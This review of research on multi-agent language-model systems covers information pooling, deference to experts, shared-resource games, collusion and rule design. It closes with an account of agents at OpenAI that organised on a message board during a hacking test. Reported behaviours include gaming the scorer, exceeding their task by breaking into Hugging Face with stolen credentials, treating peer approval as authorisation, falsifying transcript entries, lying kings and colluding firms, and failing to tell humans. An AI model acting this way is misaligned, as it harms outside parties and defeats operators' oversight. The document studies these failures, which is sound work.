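Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy was 26% when agents simply took turns and 83% with the best controller, which followed fixed rules. Single agents with all the facts averaged 70%. The problem has not disappeared in stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model, scored 43% when agents took turns, compared with 100% with the controller and 95% when a single agent had all the facts.

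Consilience also comes with a limited statistical guarantee. Before sending a request, the system tries every available request on a copy of the discussion and scores how much each would improve it. Regret is the gap between the best request and the chosen one, so if the best would improve the score by 0.30 and the chosen one by 0.25, the regret is 0.05. Using earlier discussions, the system sets a limit on regret that the controller should meet in a given round with a probability of at least, say, 90%. It replaces any choice that exceeds the limit. The guarantee covers only the quality of the next step, as measured by the system's own score, and not the whole discussion or the correctness of the answer.

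This step does not seem to improve accuracy either. The rule-based controller averaged practically the same without it, 82% on the same 12 models, and the trial runs add much more computation to each round. The choice of speaker also matters less than one might expect. In a test with Qwen3-8B, having agents take turns worked almost as well as letting the controller choose. Much of the benefit may come from telling agents to provide a new fact and state which option it rules out. Babu and colleagues took their comparison figures from earlier runs in which agents had no such instruction.

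The gain was smaller on a second set of tasks, in which agents with different preferences planned a trip. They scored 50% when they took turns and 67% with the best controller.

### When one member knows best

Besides pooling information, a group sometimes has to recognise that one member already has the answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four agents with no assigned roles in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, also presented at ICML. Each agent first answered alone, then the team talked for four rounds and took a majority vote.

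They measured the result with the relative synergy gap, the share of the best member's performance that the team loses:

relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

If the best member gets 80 questions right and the team gets 60, the gap is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. A gap of zero means the team matched its best member, and a negative gap means it did better. For tasks scored by errors, the gap is (team's error − best member's error) / best member's error.

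On five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the reported gaps range from 6.3% to 41.1%. The paper's conclusion describes these as losses "even when told who the expert is", but the results table gives them for teams that had not been told. The comparison is also stricter than it sounds, because the "best member" can be a different agent on each question, so the team is measured against always choosing the right agent to trust.

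| Test | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best member on each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Expert science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

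The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where (47.5 − 28)/47.5 = 41.1%. When teams were told which member was the expert, the gap on that test fell to 24.2%, and the gaps on the other four tests ranged from 3.7% to 6.5%. These teams also beat the best single model on four of the five tests. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### Finding the expert and following the expert

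Pappu and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the team's failure to identify the expert, which they measure by how much the team improves when told who the expert is. They attribute the rest to failure to follow the expert. The table above only partly supports their conclusion that failure to follow is the main problem. On SimpleQA, naming the expert recovered 9 of the 11.3 missing points, and failure to identify the expert also accounted for more than half of the shortfall in expert science and mathematics. Failure to follow was the larger problem on the other two tests. A firm could not name the expert in exactly the same way, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which agent had answered it correctly.

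The evidence for their conclusion is much clearer in ranking tasks. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the moon, and the team has to rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent, the expert, had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in NASA's ranking. The expert alone had an error of about 15. The team's error was 25.1 when the researchers didn't tell it who the expert was and 25.4 when they did, so identifying the expert did not improve the team's ranking.

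The damage came from mixing an expert with non-experts rather than from discussion itself, since a team in which all four agents had the expert's information scored 16.2. In one exchange, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger gaps on two of the three ranking tasks, and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. The gap also grew with team size on all three tasks.

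Earlier research found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The ranking teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both old and small models, so newer agents may defer better. Telling the agents to copy the expert unless they could prove a mistake leaves little reason to include other members, but it cut the error on the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone.

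Telling agents who knows what helped far more when the knowledge was spread across the team. In a hidden-profile task about a student election, each agent had private information about one candidate. When the team learned which agent knew about which candidate, the gap fell from 66.0% to 17.3%, which was within the margin of error.

### Protection against a saboteur

The habit of compromise can also limit the harm a saboteur does. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. The team's error barely increased in either survival task, across several team sizes. The other agents averaged in the saboteur's opinion, much as they had the expert's.

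A single saboteur did far more damage in the experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, probably because their agents had to reach agreement, whereas these teams voted after four rounds regardless. The sabotage test used only three runs per condition, and no member had expert knowledge for the team to lose. The test suggests that averaging limits the damage one bad member can do, but it does not prove that compromise protected these teams.

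### What this means for specialised agents

A committee of specialists is close to a hidden profile because each member is meant to know things the others don't. The most realistic test so far is *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which built decisions from contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and program code, and identified the smallest set of facts that settles each one. It tested eight models in three conditions. When the key facts were divided among a team's members, the team's success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single agent with all of them. When the members had to find those facts in their own documents, the rate fell by another 19.9 points.

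The second loss is nearly as large as the first, and a protocol for sharing facts does little to reduce it. HiddenBench gives each agent its private fact directly, whereas an agent reading a lease has to notice that clause 9 matters before it can tell the others. The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, because Park and colleagues used only decisions that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the key facts. Even so, a firm whose documents can be handled by one agent should probably try that first, and split the work only when volume or confidentiality requires it.

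If the firm needs a committee, the coordinator should ask broad questions. If it asks the lease agent only when the lease ends, the agent may give the date and leave out the notice period. In the finance cases, groups whose agents took turns beat groups with a coordinator that asked questions by 17.8 points when each agent held one key fact, and by 31.4 points when one agent held nearly all of them. The coordinator had asked that agent for only part of what it knew. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra disadvantage in the second case.

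Agents with nothing relevant to add can lower a team's success rate. In 44 tax cases, some agents had background documents but no key fact, and the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and reran only the final decision, success rose to 68.9%. The experiment doesn't show whether the messages were misleading or just too long, but either way an agent should be free to reply that it has found nothing. Limiting agents to very short messages also lowers success. With GPT-5.5 on two sets of legal cases, raising the limit from 32 tokens (roughly one sentence) to 128 (a short paragraph) increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%, while raising it further to 256 brought no additional gain.

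For the office move, the coordinator could ask each agent which facts in its documents bear on the choice, and collect them with their sources before anyone recommends a plan. The lease agent might report the renewal deadline, the rent agent a service charge missing from the advertised price, and the commute agent a planned station closure. One agent can then decide, or the group can take an ordinary vote, knowing all three facts. On a question that clearly belongs to one specialist, such as what the notice clause requires, the others should correct the specialist only by pointing to a specific error. That rule loses some of the protection of compromise, so the firm needs a separate check on any specialist whose answer the rest will adopt.

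## Can agents with separate goals share a resource without rules?

The three office agents share the goal of choosing a good office, so most of their problems are about information. Agents whose goals partly conflict can fail even when they all have the facts. Suppose each department of the firm runs its own agent, and all the agents draw on one allowance of computing time. Each agent finishes sooner if it takes more, but if they all take more, the allowance runs out. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 ICML position paper, calls such shared tools and resources "artificial commons".

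### How a shared stock collapses

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on. It is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Examples include fisheries, pastures and groundwater. Many such resources recover if users leave enough behind.

Imagine a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Five fishers can each catch 10 tons a month, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100.

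Now suppose one fisher catches 20 tons. Only 40 tons remain, and they grow back to 80. To refill the lake, the five fishers must again leave 50 tons in it, so next month they can catch only 30 tons, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy fisher gets 26 tons instead of 20, because the other four bear most of the second month's loss. They get 16 tons each, and the group catches 90 tons instead of 100.

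If nobody cuts back, the lake falls to 80 tons and then to 40, so in the third month it cannot supply the 60 tons the fishers want. The greedy fisher catches about 53 tons before the fish are gone, but would have caught 120 tons in a year of restraint.

### GovSim and later models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turns this lake into GovSim, a test for language models. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Five agents choose their catches privately each month, then see what everyone took and discuss it. A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 units.

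Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the resource. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Llama-3-8B emptied it in the first month every time. Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to models not working out how what they took would affect the group later. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way made the resource last longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21%.

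Cooperation was also easy to disturb. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested newer models in a similar game. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its starting size, and they cannot talk to each other. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in each of their five runs.

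This game is more forgiving than GovSim, so the result doesn't show that newer models would pass GovSim. It pays agents for what they leave in the pool as well as for what they take. An agent that takes another $3 gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of the remainder, so it comes out only 25 cents ahead.

Borah then gave one agent more power than the rest. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king can lie to the others about the size of the pool before they choose. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

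| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Poor arithmetic does not explain these collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time, yet with a king its groups emptied the pool in the first round. Good behaviour among equals is therefore weak evidence of how a group will behave once one member can take more than the others. An orchestrator that shares a computing budget with its own workers is in a similar position to the king.

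### Draining a shared energy reserve

In Borah's game with equal power, there was enough for everyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when there is slightly too little. Four agents act as households that produce and use electricity. Each has its own battery and 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day. At night it needs 10 kWh, though it can cut that by up to 3 kWh. Even if a household stores its whole surplus, it is 2.75 kWh short of its full need every night, so the four together want 11 kWh from a shared reserve.

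The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Every day it refills by an amount that depends on how full it is:

inflow = r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the refill rate. The inflow is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. In the main comparison, the researchers changed only r, which produced peak inflows of 13.75, 11, 10 and 9.17 kWh. Demand was constant at 11 kWh.

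Each agent had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted, while limiting what it switched off and what it bought from the expensive public grid. The prompt also included an explanation that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to cooperate or to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

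Each run used four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. All three models preserved the reserve as long as the peak inflow covered demand, apart from a tiny shortfall with Gemini. They all overdrew it in both conditions where the inflow fell short. At the lowest refill rate, 29 of 30 runs emptied the reserve, after about 14 rounds with Grok and 20 with GPT.

The agents could have avoided this. With the reserve half full, demand exceeded even the lowest inflow by only about 2 kWh a night, and the households could have roughly closed that gap if each had switched off half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 it could spare. Once the reserve is empty, it no longer refills by itself, and the households have to switch off or buy all 11 kWh every night.

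Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve later needed it themselves. At the lowest refill rate, the agents bought between 93% and 99% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run.

The researchers also calculated how purely selfish households would act, depending on how much they value the future. If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, selfish households preserve the reserve. At 90%, they drain it about as far as Grok did and further than the other two models did. So selfishness alone does not explain the result, and the agents acted as if they gave later rounds too little weight. The experiment does not show whether they planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills or failed to coordinate. The calculation assumes that the run never ends. Draining the reserve harms households less over 24 rounds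 than in an endless run, because they still avoid the early cutbacks but spend fewer nights without the reserve.

More reasoning helped only Gemini, cutting the reserve's average shortfall below its most productive level from 46% to 10%. GPT and Grok did not improve. Two of the three models are small versions, and nobody has reported the same test on the strongest current models.

### Three ways to add rules

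The simplest rule is an instruction to behave well. Huang and colleagues tried this with agents that competed for cheap time on graphics processors and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Two agents sometimes fast-tracked each other and delayed the rest, without agreeing to do so. In this and similar experiments, warnings to be fair often failed unless something in the environment enforced them.

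Three other experiments went further, and they differ in who has which job.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rule | Who detects a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that can punish | The researchers, but each agent decides every round whether to join | All members, who see each contribution | A member pays 1 token to take 3 from another |
| An elected leader | The winning candidate, for one round | The leader, who alone sees the true catches that round | Only criticism and the loss of votes |
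| Published penalties | The researchers, in a public file | A program that watches market data | A warning, then fines, then suspension |

#### Joining a group that can punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) reverses the commons problem by having agents pay into a shared fund instead of taking from it. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group. If all seven are in one group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its contributor. Each agent therefore does best by keeping its tokens, even though each would end up with 32 if everyone contributed all 20.

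Each agent picks one of two groups and then contributes tokens. In one group, members can afterwards spend tokens to punish or reward each other. Llama-3.3-70B chose that group 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the original experiment (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time, and in 69% of its decisions it contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which the experiment counts as free riding.

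A penalty that agents can avoid by joining another group will miss many of those it is meant for. It is also unclear how much the penalties influenced the agents that joined the group with penalties. People punished each other 1.66 times as often as they rewarded each other. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone. The threat of punishment may still have mattered, but these models may have been inclined to contribute anyway.

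Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. The models they tested all date from 2024 or early 2025, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each. The later reasoning model o3 sustained the pool in every one of Borah's runs with equal power, so reasoning does not always lead to free riding.

#### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a version of GovSim with eight agents and six rounds. Four agents are candidates, and their instructions give them different characters, from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate writes a policy for the lake, and the one with the most votes leads for that round. All the agents then decide privately how much to catch, so nothing forces them to follow the policy. The leader reports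 on the catches afterwards and is free to lie.

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections survived 129% longer than groups without a leader and 35% longer than groups with a fixed leader. When GPT-4o agents were told to be honest, leaderless groups lasted an average of 1.9 rounds, groups with a fixed leader 3.8 and groups with elections 4.5.

The type of leader mattered more than whether the leader was elected. Groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 5.8 rounds under a fixed leader who cared about the group and 1.1 rounds under a fixed competitive leader. Elections helped mostly because voters rarely chose competitive candidates, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which agents are greedy.

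The comparison with leaderless groups is less reliable. Those groups had only neutral agents, while every group with elections included at least one candidate instructed to favour the group. Such candidates tended to take modest catches, which may explain part of the improvement attributed to the vote.

These leaders had much less power than Borah's kings. They could propose a policy and describe the results, but they chose their catches at the same time as everyone else, without seeing what the others took.

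#### Publishing the penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite problem, agents that cooperate too well. Two firms, each run by an agent, sell the same two products, and the price of a product falls as the firms make more of it. If each firm leaves one product to the other, both can keep prices high at their customers' expense. Agents often divide the market this way without exchanging messages.

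The researchers compared no rule, a written ban in each agent's prompt, and public rules that an ordinary program enforced. The program looked for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort removed it from the market for several rounds. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

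A penalty of this kind deters collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that the program detects it and penalises the firm, and S is the expected loss from the penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost the firm at least $400.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules, 44.4% of those with a written ban and 5.6% of those with enforced penalties. The two firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, using either the same model or different ones. The penalties reduced average collusion in every combination, but the ban increased it when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini.

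Even when the agents could read the penalties, they did not always obey. The program had to step in during 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The study's measure of success is also weak, because it scores collusion partly by the same signs of specialisation and concentration that the program penalises. Two firms that kept prices high in a different way could have avoided both the fines and a high collusion score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

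### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the long-lasting systems tended to meet. Each experiment with rules met only some of these conditions.

| Ostrom's condition | Where the three experiments met it |
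|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | All three, since the number of agents was fixed |
| The rules fit local conditions | Elected leaders, who could change the policy every round |
| Users help to make the rules | Elected leaders |
| Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch for breaches | The punishing group, and elected leaders in part |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated breaches | Published penalties |
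| Users can settle disputes cheaply | Elected leaders, through group discussion |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | None tested this |
| Large systems have rules at several levels | None tested this |

Agents are easier to monitor than fishers because a program can log every withdrawal. But several of the conditions depend on users keeping the same identity and staying around, which agents often don't do.

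A limit of 10 tons per fisher works because fishers can't copy themselves, but an agent may be able to. If every copy gets its own share, whoever starts the most copies gets the most fish. The copies could also outvote everyone else in an election, and a suspended agent could come back under a new name. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, which surveys the methods people use against cartels, lists shifting identities and the difficulty of attribution among the unsolved problems.

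Short-lived agents are a different problem, because growing penalties affect only agents that will return to the resource. An agent that stops when its task is done loses nothing from a suspension that starts afterwards. A fine deters it only if its instructions give it a reason to save money.

Even agents that stay for a whole experiment can lack the memory that Ostrom's conditions require. *Corrupted by Reasoning* changed the agents' labels every round, so members could punish a low contribution but could not recognise a repeat offender. The energy agents saw only the current readings at each step, so they made every decision much as a newcomer would. The market experiment avoided both problems because its two firms were permanent and kept notes from round to round. Its penalties might work less well on agents that come and go.

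Rules also have to change with the resource. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents each need 7 units of fish per round. A full lake of 100 units can supply 50 every round, more than the 35 they need together. In one version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 units, so it can supply only 28. No limit on catches can then sustain all five agents indefinitely, so the group has to use savings, reduce its needs or lose a member.

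Ostrom's communities made rules for their own benefit, but agents act for principals, and a group of agents can govern itself well while harming other people. The two firms that divided their market, for example, cooperated successfully at their customers' expense. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles for groups of agents. Some resemble Ostrom's, such as reciprocal contributions and adaptable rules, but the list also includes human direction.

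For the departments that share an allowance of computing time, the simplest remedy is to give each department a share regardless of how many agents it runs, so that it gains nothing by starting more copies. The firm can charge any overuse to the department's budget, which still exists after the agent has finished its task. This charge works only if the firm can check which department's agents used the time.

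## What happened when OpenAI's agents organised themselves?

Researchers set up most of the groups in the experiments above and decided who could talk to whom. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed a group, although the company had meant each of them to work alone. They found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and developed their own rules for approving plans. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

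Two main accounts appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the group worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. A technical report by OpenAI covers the intrusion and what the company's staff noticed.

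### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

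Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no access to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for other routes, and some noticed traces of other agents on a server that supplied software to all of them. Late on 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

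Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the scorer would also examine their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of the group's later work, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include. The AI Village agents had similarly searched for an imaginary mailing list, although the belief about the scorer at least had a plausible source.

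### How coordinators emerged

The agents never chose a leader. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that the second agent could "take over research".

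The successor thought that too many agents were duplicating each other's work, so it began to hand out assignments. It sent hundreds, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that led back to the successor. The successor was influential but far from in control, since most assignments came from other agents.

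Different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face. One took the role after becoming the first agent to run commands on the company's servers. It and others assigned agents to separate "lanes". The successor sent some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and their own test, and seemed to lose interest when they found none. Agents apparently gained influence by having a large budget, useful information or a recent success. This resembled Cursor's planners and workers, except that no engineer had assigned the roles.

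Agents also did a lot of work for each other without getting anything in return. They posted discoveries that could no longer help with their own tasks, and explicit trades were rare. Some of the experiments with shared funds had free riders, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that benefited from the shared work while leaving it to others. This may be because nearly all of these agents were copies of a model trained to collaborate, and most of them had the same goal.

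### How the group approved plans

An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan, or GO to approve one, but the agents did not take formal votes. Some shared files had a named owner. HOLD, VETO and GO messages, together with assignments and proposals, made up only about 5% of the traffic that the investigators could classify. In most messages, agents shared or requested information.

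Agents often announced a plan and went ahead unless somebody objected. In one case, a file disappeared that only its owner was supposed to change, and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Treating silence as consent makes sense only if the other agents have time to read the proposal.

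A single veto could stop an agent's plan. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the group to consent to the email or veto it. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that cast the veto seems to be the one that had found the Hugging Face login credentials used in the attack.

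Approval from another agent could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no agent on the board had authority over Hugging Face's systems. In earlier experiments by Xie and colleagues, false claims had similarly spread much further when they looked official.

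Agents could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing their messages digitally, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, not that this agent had the right to give orders.

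### Giving up a run for the group

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and they looked for agents with little budget left. They also approached agents that had already seen the flag for their task. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next.

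The recruiters mainly argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose and the others had much to gain. One agent agreed to an experiment but later tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment, since it could no longer score and the result would save "hundreds". The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away the remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators are not certain that it went ahead. An agent with a very large budget also hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

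This reasoning followed from the mistake about the scorer. A poisoned agent already had a flag that would have passed, so it was giving up a success it believed it had lost. The agents could not discover this by consulting each other, because they all relied on the same reading of the paper.

Some agents put their own task first. The agent that invented one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but removed the experiment minutes before submitting because it estimated that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit. Other experiments went wrong. One volunteer announced a test and promised to report back, but the others never heard from it again. Within about ten minutes, they were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

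### Joining the attack, objecting and staying silent

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. The agents then ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

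Few of the agents needed an order to join the attack. The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, but did not check the labels closely. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Seeing other agents take part also influenced some. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity in the experiments with misleading peers, but these agents also had a goal of their own that the attack seemed to serve.

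Agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong, and a few acted on it. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using its stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI quotes others that left the board after seeing what was happening there, and reports that some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. Neither account gives the number of agents that withdrew. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, but that doesn't show that they would have refused, since many may never have found it.

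Agents almost never considered telling a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it, and none in which an agent tried. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one. Several instead raised their concerns on the board, which agents had come to consult as an authority and whose members were all agents. One of them called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

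### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI owned every agent in the group and could have stopped them all. Its staff also had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
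| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down the shared server, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert revealed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to the intrusion |

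In early July, staff fixed a damaged server and a security flaw, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for one another. They had a new board the day after testing resumed. By the time OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the attack had been over for a week.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitors knowing what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert identified the message board but let the run continue.

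OpenAI's staff did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI model ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How far the investigation could go

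Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company responded. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about the text.

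The first set of about 285 transcripts covered around 30% of the activity in the attack, while the final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

No team could have read that much material in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack, analyse most of it. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it lied, but are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable because simple searches and cross-checks support them. Findings about motives, and about how rarely something happened, depend more on the model's judgement.

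Some of the records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), apparently in small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries, which the investigators found in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

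### Who was responsible?

Much of the coverage focused on the agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes agents that built an organisation, sacrificed their own members and knew they were breaking the rules. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and stresses that no human directed the agents.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to saying the agents went "rogue". He thinks this treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the break-in possible. OpenAI let the agents choose their methods, so he argues that it had to maintain the limits on those choices even though it could not predict what the agents would do. Singh also points out that each team saw a different problem. A researcher might notice odd behaviour in one transcript, a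 security system might flag a suspicious login, and an engineer might see a failing server. Nobody put these together and asked whether the test as a whole should continue.

Singh compares the decision to resume testing with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that NASA's staff repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable, and that each decision to proceed made the next one easier. Singh wants a safety team to review the findings of both research and security staff before a test restarts. The team could refuse the restart and would have to record its reasons.

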